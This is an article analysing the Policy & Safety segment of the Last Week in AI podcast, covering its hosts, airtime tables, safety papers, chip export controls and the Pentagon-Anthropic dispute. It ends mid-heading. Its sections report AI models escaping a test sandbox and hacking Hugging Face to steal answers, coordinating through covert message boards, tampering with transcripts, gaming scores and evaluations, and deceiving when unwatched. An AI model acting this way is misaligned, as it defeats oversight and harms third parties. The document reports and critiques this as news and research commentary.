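# The "Policy & Safety" Segment of the Last Week in AI Podcast

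## The podcast, its hosts and how the segment is put together

Andrey Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris host *Last Week in AI*, a weekly news podcast about artificial intelligence. Each episode runs one to two hours and covers a dozen to thirty recent stories, grouped into standing segments. The Policy & Safety segment covers AI accidents and misuse, what governments do about AI, and research on AI safety.

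A few terms recur in the segment. Much of the research it covers comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This research mostly deals with alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, or with interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. Government stories often concern compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run models. Export controls limit the sale of certain goods abroad, here mainly AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. They are one tool of compute governance, which means steering AI development by tracking or restricting access to compute. The hosts also discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and existential risk (x-risk), the risk of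 human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Origins and hosts

The podcast comes from Skynet Today, an online publication about AI, which is still listed as the publisher in Last Week in AI's podcast feed (2026). The address of Last Week in AI's TuneIn page (2024) still contains an older name, *Let's Talk AI*. A text newsletter shares the podcast's current name and website, but it covers more stories and has its own numbering. Issue 343 covered the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when the podcast was at episode #256.

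The podcast's news is sometimes more than a week old when an episode comes out. The hosts recorded #239 on 25 March 2026 and released it on 6 April, with an apology from Kurenkov, who had been travelling. In August he apologised again, in a note to Last Week in AI's subscribers (2026), for a "silent pause" in the newsletter, which he attributed to work, and he suspended paid subscriptions. Last Week in AI's Castbox page (2026) showed 2,566 subscribers in April 2026, but many other apps carry the podcast, so its total audience can't be estimated from this figure.

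Kurenkov finished a PhD at Stanford in 2023, as he mentioned in Last Week in AI's *#168* (2024), and works at Astrocade, a generative-AI startup. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which works on AI and national security and has written reports for the US government. He also wrote *Quantum Physics Made Me Do It*, a popular book that covers topics from physics to the future of sentience.

That book is the best clue to when Harris joined. The notes for episode #118, in April 2023, open with a plug for "Jeremie's new book", so he had joined by then at the latest. The notes for Last Week in AI's *#116* (2023), which came out on 31 March, name no host.

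The segment's heading changed over the same few weeks. It was "Policy & Societal Impacts" in #116 and #118, "Policy & Safety & Societal Impacts" in Last Week in AI's *#119* (2023), and "AI Safety, Policy & Societal Impacts" in #120. Last Week in AI's early show notes (2023) first use the plain "Policy & Safety" in #121, on 7 May 2023.

The segment covered AI safety before the word "safety" appeared in its heading. The segment in #116 included the open letter that asked AI labs to pause for six months, and #118 led with a researcher's call to bomb data centres. The timing of the new heading fits the idea that Harris, the new co-host, prompted it, but the loud public argument about AI risk that spring could have been enough to prompt the change.

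The first segment under the new name covered a paper on the alignment problem, a former OpenAI researcher's estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe, a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, and a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies. A listener in 2026 would recognise this mix. Stories about societal impacts took longer to disappear from the segment. In #127, that June, it opened with workers who had lost their jobs to ChatGPT and become dog walkers.

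### How an episode runs

An episode opens with banter, a preview of the news and often a slot for listener comments. The usual segments follow: Tools & Apps, Applications & Business, Projects & Open Source, Research & Advancements, Policy & Safety, and Synthetic Media & Art. Kurenkov and Harris drop or reorder segments freely. Policy & Safety normally comes in the second half, but it was the first segment in episode #254, in August 2026. The show notes list a start time for each story, and the hosts often combine several articles on the same event into one story. In 2023 and 2024, they split many segments into a few longer discussions and a "lightning round" of short ones.

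The speaker labels in the transcript of #168 show how the hosts divided the work. Gavin Purcell of the podcast *AI for Humans* filled in for Harris. Policy & Safety had five stories: the EU's AI Act, a Colorado law on high-risk AI systems, a US Senate spending plan, Google DeepMind's framework for assessing dangerous models, and the safety pledges that companies made at a summit in Seoul. Kurenkov introduced all five and summarised the news, Purcell reacted, and Kurenkov sometimes replied with a point of his own.

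Kurenkov explained, for instance, that Colorado's law requires "reasonable care" to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Purcell objected to fifty states each writing their own rules, and said the prospect of non-technical lawmakers doing so worried him almost more than alignment did. He also said that AI companies' spending on lobbyists had grown fast, and Kurenkov added that the lobbyists tended to play down the danger of AI. Kurenkov said the Seoul pledges were words, and that it remained to be seen whether they would turn into actions.

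Last Week in AI's *#232* (2026), with Harris present, starts its news in the same way. One host describes OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and the other responds at length. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the context suggests that Kurenkov describes the plan and Harris responds.

The hosts spend between half a minute and eleven minutes on listener comments, and skip them in some episodes. Many comments are about the podcast itself. One reviewer on Apple Podcasts asked the hosts to keep the show weekly rather than daily, and Kurenkov agreed on air in #168. Other comments raise policy or safety questions, and answering them can extend the Policy & Safety segment. In #232 a listener asked whether the labs still screen for "authoritarian lockdown", the possibility that AI could make a regime impossible to overthrow. Kurenkov passed the question to Harris "as the safety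 hawk". Harris accepted the label and explained that populations have brought down authoritarian governments in the past because together they had more power than the state, and that AI surveillance could end that. Kurenkov disagreed with part of the answer, and they discussed it until they agreed that the subject needed its own episode.

### Does Harris lead the segment?

Harris's absences suggest that the segment is not his alone, although the "safety hawk" exchange suggests that he leads it and Kurenkov is the general presenter. Jon Krohn, host of the *SuperDataScience* podcast, replaced Harris in #184 (2024) and #186, and Daniel Bashir replaced him in #220 (2025). Harris then missed four numbered episodes in a row in the autumn of 2025. Erik Schnultz co-hosted #223 (2025), Purcell returned for #224 (2025), and Michelle Lee co-hosted #225 (2025) and #226. Harris was back for #227 (2025),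 which the hosts recorded on 5 December.

Policy & Safety still covered stories in detail while he was away. Last Week in AI's notes for #226 (2025) list four stories in the segment. It spent seven and a half minutes on a technical paper about how models that learn to cheat in training can become misaligned more broadly, which was longer than either of the two papers in that episode's research segment got.

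So Kurenkov can run the segment without Harris, including its technical part. Episode #168 doesn't show whether Harris takes over the introductions when he is there, because he was absent. "Leads" is probably the wrong word in any case, since Kurenkov moves the show from story to story and turns to Harris for questions about catastrophe or state power.

### How much of the show it takes up

The table shows how long the segment lasted in ten episodes, based on the start times in the show notes. Each length is measured from the start of Policy & Safety to the start of whatever follows it, or to the end of the episode if nothing does. Five episodes are from April and May 2026, using Last Week in AI's spring show notes (2026), and five are from July to September.

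| Episode | Policy & Safety (min:sec) | Whole episode (min) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| #240 | 39:15 | 104 | 38% |
| #241 | 39:48 | 119 | 33% |
| #242 | 10:56 | 90 | 12% |
| #243 | 25:16 | 112 | 23% |
| #244 | 16:16 | 115 | 14% |
| **April–May** | **131:31** | **540** | **24%** |
| #252 | 26:30 | 85 | 31% |
| #253 | 41:08 | 103 | 40% |
| #254 | 74:04 | 118 | 63% |
| #255 | 16:29 | 103 | 16% |
| #256 | 32:27 | 74 | 44% |
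| **July–September** | **190:38** | **483** | **39%** |

These figures are approximate. According to the notes for #256 (2026) and #255 (2026), sponsor inserts shift the times, and those for #252 to #254 put the error at a couple of minutes. An advertisement before the segment should shift its start and end equally, leaving its length unchanged. But the running times may include advertisements that the start times leave out, and in #240, #241 and #252, where the segment comes last, its length includes the sign-off. A two-minute error hardly matters for #254 but would change the share for #242 from 12% to 10% or 14%.

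The segment's spring share looks normal for the period. The segment also took about a quarter of the time in the previous five episodes, #235 to #239, according to the same notes and the running times in Last Week in AI's archive (2026). Its share was smaller in 2023, when it took 111 of the 577 minutes before the outros, or 19%, in six episodes from May to July (#123 to #127 and #129).

The summer jump to 39% is harder to read as a change of policy. Without episode #254, the share is 32%. A single story also accounts for much of the rise. The hosts spent about 62 minutes across four episodes on an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Without those minutes, the segment takes up 129 of the remaining 421 minutes, or 31%. That is still seven points above the spring figure, but the gap may well be chance, because the comparison uses only five episodes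 from each season and the share ranged from 12% to 38% within the spring alone.

### What fills the time

The same ten episodes contain 59 Policy & Safety items. Judging by their titles, they fall into three main groups. The first is research, which includes papers, tests of models and measurements. The second is incidents, which includes accidents, misuse, propaganda, attacks on AI companies, and follow-up stories about any of these. The third covers laws, court rulings, military and intelligence use of AI, relations between states, and appeals to governments.

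| Kind of story | April–May: items | April–May: minutes | July–September: items | July–September: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 70 | 6 | 38 |
| Incidents and misuse | 6 | 17 | 10 | 92 |
| Government and geopolitics | 12 | 41 | 12 | 54 |
| None of these | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 59 items, 24 are about government and geopolitics, 16 are about research and 16 are about incidents. The other three fit none of these categories, including a story on teenage boys who date chatbots. Some placements are debatable. For example, an article on AI images that President Trump likes to share counts here as misuse, but another reader might call it politics.

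In the spring, research made up a third of the items but more than half of the segment's time, because Kurenkov and Harris spent about seven minutes on a paper and only three or four on a government story. In the summer, incidents took the largest share of the time, averaging nine minutes each, and research fell to a fifth. The government share of the time barely changed, from 31% to 28%. Large incidents seem to take time away from papers more than from policy news.

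All of these counts depend on how the hosts categorize stories, which they do inconsistently. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", they covered a judge's order against the label under Policy & Safety in #240, but covered the company's defeat in an appeals court under Applications & Business a week later. Theyeventually treated China's ban on the founders of the startup Manus leaving the country as policy, but China's veto of Meta's takeover of Manus as business. They also put record Chinese imports of American chipmaking tools through Singapore and Malaysia under business. In January 2024, they discussed *Sleeper Agents*, a safety paper on models that remain deceptive after safety training, under Research & Advancements, according to Last Week in AI's winter show notes (2024).

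Some policy and safety stories run in other parts of the podcast, so the segment somewhat understates how much the podcast covers these subjects. Counting those stories would have little effect on the comparison between the two periods. Four from April and May (the appeals ruling, a later order in the same case, the Manus takeover and the chip tools) total about twelve minutes and would raise the spring share from 24% to between 26% and 27%. Two from the summer, on AI sales to blacklisted Chinese groups and the hacking ability of OpenAI's coming Astra model, total eleven minutes and would raise the summer share from 39% to 42%.

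## How the segment covers safety research and AI incidents

Going by Last Week in AI's start times, eight of the ten research papers in the Policy & Safety segments of April and May 2026 got between four and seven minutes each. Those eight included a method for changing a model's behaviour by editing its training data, a test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and a study of the damage language models do to documents they are asked to edit. Harris had already said in March, in Last Week in AI's *#239* (2026), that the available papers kept moving towards alignment and control.

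The three longest paper discussions in the spring and summer episodes were all about work by Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* got 14 minutes, and *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* got 11 each. A story about AI-designed viruses, which the hosts took from the New York Times, got 10 minutes, according to Last Week in AI. Anthropic's papers probably get this much time because it publishes so much safety research, but the research the hosts explain most fully is therefore mostly one frontier lab's account of its own work.

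The hosts also cover some safety research as part of product news. When labs release a new model, they publish a "system card", a report on the model's abilities and risks. In #241, the hosts discussed the card for Claude Opus 4.7 at length under Tools & Apps.

### A paper in fourteen minutes

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* deals with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The transcript of Last Week in AI's *#241* (2026) has no speaker labels, but the context suggests that Harris explains the paper and Kurenkov adds most of the caveats.

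Harris first explained that researchers study a stand-in for the real problem, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Here the weak model was an old Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the strong one was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The researchers train the weak model on part of a dataset, using correct answers. The weak model then labels the rest of the data, with some mistakes. The strong model trains on those flawed labels, while another copy of it trains on the correct ones for comparison.

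The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a model's accuracy on a test. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

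Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. The agents worked in parallel, proposed their own experiments, and shared code and findings. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week on the same problem using fairly standard methods. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. Harris called this some of the best alignment news he had seen in a year.

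He also named the main restriction, which is that the agents had a score to improve, while most alignment work has none because nobody has a metric for whether a system is well-behaved. Harris hoped that progress would carry over anyway, as it had when models that learned to predict the next word turned out to be able to converse and reason. That comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because labs first had to build a measure of a good answer. They turned text predictors into chatbots largely through further training on examples and human ratings.

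Harris also reported some cheating by the agents. On questions with two possible answers, an agent could submit its predictions twice with one answer changed, and learn the correct answer from the change in its score. The researchers threw out many intermediate results because of tricks like this. Harris said there was no time for the paper's other examples.

Kurenkov was less impressed. Both models were tiny, and the method might fail on larger ones. The agents had also run many experiments against the same test, so a good score could be luck. Earlier research on other models had recovered about 90% of the gap on such tasks, which made 97% less surprising. Kurenkov also wondered whether the agents had better ideas than the two humans or simply tried more of them. He said this matters because nobody can run a million experiments on a large model.

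Harris replied that alignment researchers usually start with small models, and that the step from 90% to 97% is hard. The second point doesn't answer Kurenkov, since the two figures come from different models. They agreed that the human baseline was ambiguous, and Kurenkov said Anthropic's blog post had little about it. The baseline is the weakest part of the result as they presented it. If two people with a week and ordinary tools were bound to score low, the gap between 23% and 97% mainly reflects how many attempts the agents could make.

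The segment covered the paper fairly, including the doubts about it. The machine-written summary that accompanies the transcript is worse. It includes both percentages and the restriction to problems with a clear metric, but leaves out luck, model size and the human baseline.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The other two long discussions were about interpretability. In Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explained the method of the emotion paper. The researchers gave the model stories about people who felt various emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories to get an "emotion vector", a list of numbers representing a pattern of activity. They could then measure how much of the pattern was present at a given step of the model's work, and could add the vector for "calm" or "desperation"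 to the model's activity.

*Platformer* described the vector as representing "the feeling inside the LLM", which this method can't establish. Stories about sad people can reveal the model's concept of sadness, but not whether the model feels anything. Anthropic's title refers only to "emotion concepts". Last Week in AI's notes for #240 mention research on "emotion vectors", in quotation marks, but don't explain the distinction.

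Ten days after recording #240, the hosts discussed a paper that gives a reason for caution about such experiments. They said its researchers had repeated an Anthropic technique on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. The researchers compared the model's activity on a neutral prompt with its activity on a prompt suggesting that safety researchers were watching. Subtracting the difference, a vector, made the model less likely to detect that it was being tested. But vectors from unrelated prompts could work just as well, and the most effective vector in the study was random.

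The same control matters for the emotion study. When behaviour changes after researchers add the "desperation" vector, the change is evidence about desperation only if a random vector of similar strength doesn't cause it too.

It also weakens a claim Harris appears to have made earlier in #241. Anthropic had used the technique on Opus 4.7 and found that the model deceived more often when it was less able to recognise a test. Harris called this evidence of causation, not just correlation. The steering did cause the change, but a random vector might have caused it too, in which case the model's belief about being watched may not be the reason. Kurenkov raised a different objection at the time, that some test prompts were so heavy-handed that a model didn't need much intelligence to recognise them. Harris also described the technique as new with Opus 4.7, although outside researchers had already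 had time to reproduce it.

The global workspace paper required much more reading. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), Anthropic published the roughly 150-page paper on 7 July, with outside reviews and interactive demonstrations. Kurenkov and Harris recorded episode #252 four days later.

In cognitive science, a "global workspace" is a shared store of information that many separate mental processes can use. Anthropic's researchers argue that a language model has something similar, a readable "J-space" where it appears to hold concepts. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each input to a calculation changes each output. The "verbalizable" representations in the title are roughly those the model can put into words.

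Last Week in AI's notes for #252 (2026) call the work an "interpretability method", which covers the tool but omits the larger claim about how language models are organised. The two need separate evidence, since the tool could be useful even if the comparison with a workspace were wrong. Eleven minutes can cover only a small part of 150 pages. The outside reviews gave the hosts some criticism to draw on in the same week, though Anthropic published those too.

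### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails for the test, but nobody had told them to break out and steal the answers. The show notes for the four episodes that covered the story indicate what the hosts discussed and how they framed it, but not what each host argued.

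| Episode | Recorded | Minutes on the story | News in the show notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| #253 | 29 July | 13½ | An OpenAI model escapes and hacks Hugging Face to get test answers |
| #254 | 9 August | 29 | The agents hacked other services and coordinated through a covert message board |
| #255 | 26 August | 5½ | OpenAI tightens security and pauses a major training run for two weeks |
| #256 | 3 September | 13½ | Thousands of agents took part and sent tens of thousands of messages |

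At the time of the first recording, the public knew more about the attack than about the escape. Hugging Face had just published a detailed timeline of the attack, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agent had escaped. The hosts worked from one article about OpenAI's statement and another about the human mistake behind the incident. The summary in Last Week in AI's notes for #253 (2026) is rightly qualified with "reportedly". The notes also refer to a single model, whereas Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* refers to "a group of OpenAI models". The Center for AI Safety later identified two kinds: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model.

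The same episode also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found widespread cheating in its evaluations. This suggested that the motive behind the break-in was common, even if the break-in itself was extreme. The hosts spent a total of seven minutes on this study and one on Claude's values in different languages. They spent about as long on a bill in Congress that the break-in had prompted.

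By 9 August the story had grown. The Center for AI Safety reported that the models had been loose for several days before OpenAI realised, and that they had hacked other companies too. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Lawfare that OpenAI basically hadn't known until Hugging Face came to it. The day before the recording, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a plain-language reconstruction, which The Signal summarised. In his account, the models built a message board during training, OpenAI wiped it, and the models rebuilt it before the attack.

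Kurenkov and Harris opened the news in #254 with OpenAI's failure, then covered incidents involving Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and the AI Security Institute's own tests. The five stories took 48 minutes, and the hosts then turned to the proposed White House model reviews. Grouping the stories was a good editorial decision because it showed listeners that OpenAI's failure was not unique. They divided the time very unevenly, with less than a minute for Meta and seven minutes for Anthropic. Anthropic had investigated its three break-ins itself and described them in a blog post. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* includes the post in its reading list.

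Episode #255 covered OpenAI's response. According to Last Week in AI, the two-week pause raised the question of whether safety was becoming a bottleneck for model releases. The hosts spent little more than half as long on it as on a report on an AI-guided drone that killed three people in Ukraine.

The hosts had no outside investigation to discuss until #256, and by then they had used 48 of the story's 62 minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent six days on the incident, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The new details included the number of agents and messages and the agents' tampering with transcripts. Last Week in AI linked these details to growing calls for mandatory outside audits.

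The first account's explanation, that the models were trying to get the test answers, held up in later reports. The reported scale grew in nearly every episode and kept growing afterwards. On 4 September, the day after the recording, Willison (2026) linked to the discovery of another message board that OpenAI's agents had used.

On 30 September, *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026), from the podcast's sister newsletter, Last Week in AI, covered OpenAI's disclosure of nine incidents, most of them during training. One dated from May, so the Hugging Face break-in had a precedent. In another, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an escape within 15 minutes and staff stopped the run in under three hours, a clear improvement on several days in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident was the most severe the company had found so far,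 although it was still searching its logs.

### Speed, corrections and guests

The hosts read quickly but often publish slowly, which loses some of the benefit. When a listener asked why episodes came out as much as two weeks after recording, Kurenkov said in Last Week in AI that he was often tired after work and put off a job that might take ten minutes. Episode #256 came out on 8 September, five days after its recording and four days after Willison's post about the new message board. It also missed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which is described in the notes as unfortunate.

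Later episodes can correct earlier ones, as happened with the Hugging Face coverage, but a listener who hears only the first instalment misses the correction. On 22 September, the notes for #253 on the radio.de copy of Last Week in AI's feed still described a single OpenAI model and didn't refer to the later findings.

Outside experts rarely appear on the show to fill in what the hosts can't know. Last Week in AI's episode list (2025) shows guests on four of the 29 numbered episodes from October 2024 to June 2025, and all the guests were stand-in co-hosts. Kurenkov and Harris presented all ten spring and summer 2026 episodes by themselves.

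The show covers independent written work, such as METR's investigation and the steering study, and Kurenkov can be a demanding reader. But only someone involved in the research can answer some questions. For example, a researcher who worked on the weak-to-strong paper could have told the hosts how many experiments the two humans had run.

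## Chips, export controls and national security

Much of what Kurenkov and Harris say about China is based on the argument that the United States and its allies can slow a rival's progress in AI if they stop selling it the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. Training and running the best AI models takes a vast amount of computing, and very few companies supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

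The hosts discussed Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips in detail in Last Week in AI's *#231* (2026). The transcript, like the others from 2026, has no speaker labels, but the context suggests that Kurenkov presents the story and Harris explains the supply chain. Chinese companies had ordered as many as two million H200s, Nvidia's flagship chip before its current Blackwell generation, and Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Kurenkov said the chips cost about $27,000 each, so Nvidia could miss out on a lot of money. Harris replied that TSMC could make enough processors, but there was a shortage of capacity for packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit. Blackwell chips go through the same packaging lines, so more H200s for China would mean fewer Blackwells for American companies.

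This answers the complaint that export controls only reduce American firms' sales. Nvidia may lose a Chinese customer, but an American AI company gets a better chip sooner. That depends on packaging being the scarce step, which may not last. According to the machine-written summary of Last Week in AI's #232, a week later, the bottleneck was moving to the processors themselves, with demand for TSMC's newest production lines at three times their capacity. The H200 comes from an older line, so if that is the bottleneck, selling it to China would take less supply from American buyers.

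Harris also thinks a chip shortage makes itself worse. In Last Week in AI's *#233* (2026), he said that Chinese companies have so many users that serving them takes up almost all their available chips, leaving few for research. His example was Baidu, whose Ernie assistant had about 200 million users. American companies face the same trade-off, but they can buy more chips. Some Chinese executives agree about the shortage. Justin Lin of Alibaba, whose remarks the hosts covered in #231, put the chance of a Chinese lab overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic below 20% and blamed a lack of computing power. But Chinese labs that want more chips have a reason to emphasize the shortage.

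In #233 the hosts discussed several startups that had raised money on the idea that AI now needs new insights more than bigger computers. Harris said that if that is right, the contest over chips matters less, although more compute would probably still help under any approach.

### How chips and models get through

Smuggling is the simplest of several weak points in the controls. In early 2025 the podcast covered reports that Blackwell chips were reaching China despite the ban. Going by the start times in *#228* (2025), recorded that December, the hosts discussed an American operation against a smuggling network with links to China for two minutes, and an unusual security review that Nvidia's chips would have to pass before export for only 45 seconds. In #240, in April 2026, they discussed for about two minutes US lawmakers' questioning of whether Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remarks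 about smuggling had misled regulators.

The podcast gives chip smuggling only short slots, though it could defeat the export controls. The evidence of smuggling has also grown stronger. CSIS's *Trump's National AI Framework and Super Micro's Chip Smuggling Indictment* covered charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. An indictment is better evidence than an anonymous report of smuggling because it names a person and prosecutors must prove its charges in court.

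China can also make its own chips. In 2024 the podcast covered a claim that they were only three years behind TSMC's. In the notes for #229 (Last Week in AI, 2025), the hosts reported progress by Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. In #232 they covered an image model that the Chinese company Zhipu had trained entirely on Huawei chips with Huawei software. This showed that a Chinese company could train a substantial model without Nvidia, although an image model is a much easier test than a frontier language model.

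A guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* was far less impressed by Chinese production. He expected China to need until late 2027 to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, which would put it five years behind. He also said that TSMC had made many of Huawei's 910B chips, which had then entered China illegally. If so, some of the chips that appear to be Chinese-made were also smuggled. The three-year and five-year figures can both be right, because a factory may be able to make a small phone processor well before it can make large AI chips in the quantities needed for training.

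A developer can copy a strong model without smuggled chips by distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* discussed a senior US official's claim that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had used both distillation and Blackwell chips for its next model. If both parts of the claim are true, the export controls failed in two ways on the same project. They may still have slowed it, since smuggled chips are harder to get in bulk and a company that distils has to wait for someone else's model.

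### The bet on the H200

American policy on chip exports has changed often, which makes it hard to follow. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's rules on which countries could buy which chips, and in April 2025 his administration restricted even the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The administration then allowed sales of the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of each sale.

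In #228 the hosts spent almost five minutes on a report that China's government would limit access to the H200. By #231, in January, Huang had said that nobody should expect an announcement from Beijing and that purchase orders would just arrive. Harris agreed, saying he would be shocked if China refused and that if the Trump administration allowed the sales, "the H200s will ship". He suggested checking the prediction in a later episode.

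Two or three weeks later, the hosts discussed a Reuters report that China had approved imports of about 400,000 H200 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were waiting for approval. Harris recalled saying clearly that China would "open the floodgates", and counted the news as proof. Kurenkov pointed out that the report relied on unnamed sources and wasn't a formal announcement, which Harris accepted.

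Harris was right about the direction, but the result was weaker than he remembered. The approval covered 400,000 of the two million chips in the reported orders, Beijing was still deciding on the conditions, and approval to import the chips didn't mean they had been delivered. At the price Kurenkov quoted, the approved chips are worth about $10.8 billion, of which the US government would collect $2.7 billion. Nvidia could have supplied them all from the 700,000 chips it was said to have in stock, so this first batch need not have reduced the supply of Blackwells to American buyers.

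The episode also bears on the main argument against the controls, that they push China to build its own industry. Paul Triolo, an analyst who spoke to AI Proem, argued that asking whether China can "catch up" with Nvidia is too narrow. He said the controls have led Chinese companies to work on the whole system at once, including chips, tools, packaging, memory and software. Zhipu's model fits that account. But Beijing's hesitation over the H200 suggests that lifting the controls wouldn't reverse the effect. A government that limits purchases of a better foreign chip probably wants to keep customers for its own chipmakers, and it has that motive whether or not Washington allows the sale.

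By July 2026, there was talk that Beijing might impose restrictions of its own by curbing overseas access to Chinese models. The hosts covered this in #252, and the *AI Proem* interview opened with the same debate. Such curbs would suggest that Chinese labs had not simply copied everything from American ones.

### Secrets and open models

Chip controls are of limited use if China can steal the AI built with the chips. On the podcast Limitless, a guest named Jeremie, almost certainly Jeremie Harris, said he would bet on America to build AGI first, but that China would then steal it immediately. He also said that electricity wasn't a limit for China, which had added as much generating capacity in ten years as the whole United States has.

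Harris argued in Last Week in AI's *#174* (2024) that security at the labs was weak. A hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of how the company designed its technology, though not the models themselves. OpenAI told its staff and board but didn't tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Harris thought the company shouldn't be the one to decide that. He also argued that plans for the next training run were worth more to a thief than the current model, which would soon be out of date. He later added, in #233, that if one idea could save a rival billions of dollars in computing, someone could give it away in a ten-minute conversation.

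A foreign military can use an openly published model without stealing it. In Last Week in AI's *#188* (2024), the hosts discussed reports that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence-analysis tool called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Others had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Meta's terms forbid military use but did not prevent either project. Harris said Meta was handing over America's "crown jewels" and propping up China's defence AI, and that many Chinese startups ran on Llama. Meta argued that America must embrace open source or lose its lead to China. Harris called this argument "complete insanity", but asked listeners to send him any good counterargument.

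Harris described open release as a way for Meta to recruit researchers, which drew one of Kurenkov's clearest objections on a security topic. Kurenkov called the description unfair, saying that Meta also believed openness speeds up progress, wanted developers to use its software, and gained when rivals' models lost value. He added that Alibaba's Qwen models showed China could train good models itself. He agreed that military use was a real drawback that people had to weigh against the benefits. Harris then narrowed his claim to Meta's national security argument, which Kurenkov agreed was "kind of just BS".

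Kurenkov's weakest point was that it would be a much bigger deal if Meta released a model with 400 billion parameters, because Meta had already done so that July. His point about Qwen has held up better. In episode #233, fifteen months later, the hosts discussed Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model whose developer reported higher scores than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on several tests. Llama may have helped Chinese labs reach this level, but they no longer depend on it.

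Soon after the ChatBIT reports, Meta allowed US agencies and defence contractors to use Llama. Harris compared Meta's licence terms to a "do not shoot" note on a loaded gun. Kurenkov said even allowing these groups to use Llama would meet resistance in liberal Silicon Valley, and Harris conceded it wasn't a trivial decision.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In #232, in January 2026, the hosts had touched on the question behind the Pentagon dispute. Kurenkov was more worried about whom companies would work with than about whether they could control their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the Defense Department, which had just added xAI. He said a government would always find someone "happy to just give you the AI to do the bad things". Harris questioned whether the military work was bad, given the competition with China.

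Events soon tested Kurenkov's claim. On 24 February, according to Brookings, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use of its models. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and made a contract with OpenAI. So the Pentagon did find another supplier within days, but the hosts disagreed about whether it wanted one for "bad things".

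*Platformer* reported that the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude by 5:01 p.m. on the Friday. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing factories to make munitions, or might treat it as a supply chain risk. *Platformer* called the threats incoherent, which seems right, since the first implies that the military needs Claude and the second that its suppliers shouldn't use it.

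Kurenkov and Harris recorded Last Week in AI's *#235* (2026) on the day the deadline ran out and released it four days later. They returned to the dispute when Anthropic sued, in an episode recorded on 13 March (Last Week in AI, 2026), and again in #240 and #241, when the company won a court order and then lost on appeal. Last Week in AI's *#337*, an issue of Kurenkov's newsletter, reported that a growing number of users were cancelling ChatGPT over OpenAI's military deal. The dispute came up again in #256, in September. By then, CSIS reported, a federal judge had struck down the designation.

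The threat to use the Defense Production Act makes an earlier discussion relevant again. In #188 the hosts covered a rule proposed under the same Act by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The rule would have required companies to report large training runs and purchases of computing clusters every quarter, and to answer follow-up questions within seven days. Critics objected to using wartime powers in peacetime. Harris thought the legal ground was solid because the Act lets a president do a very wide range of things for national defence, and he noted that no leading lab had gone to court.

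He expected the reporting scheme to be "sticky", but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it less than three months later. Harris had counted the law's breadth in the rule's favour, and that same breadth made Hegseth's threat believable in 2026.

### Government gates on new models

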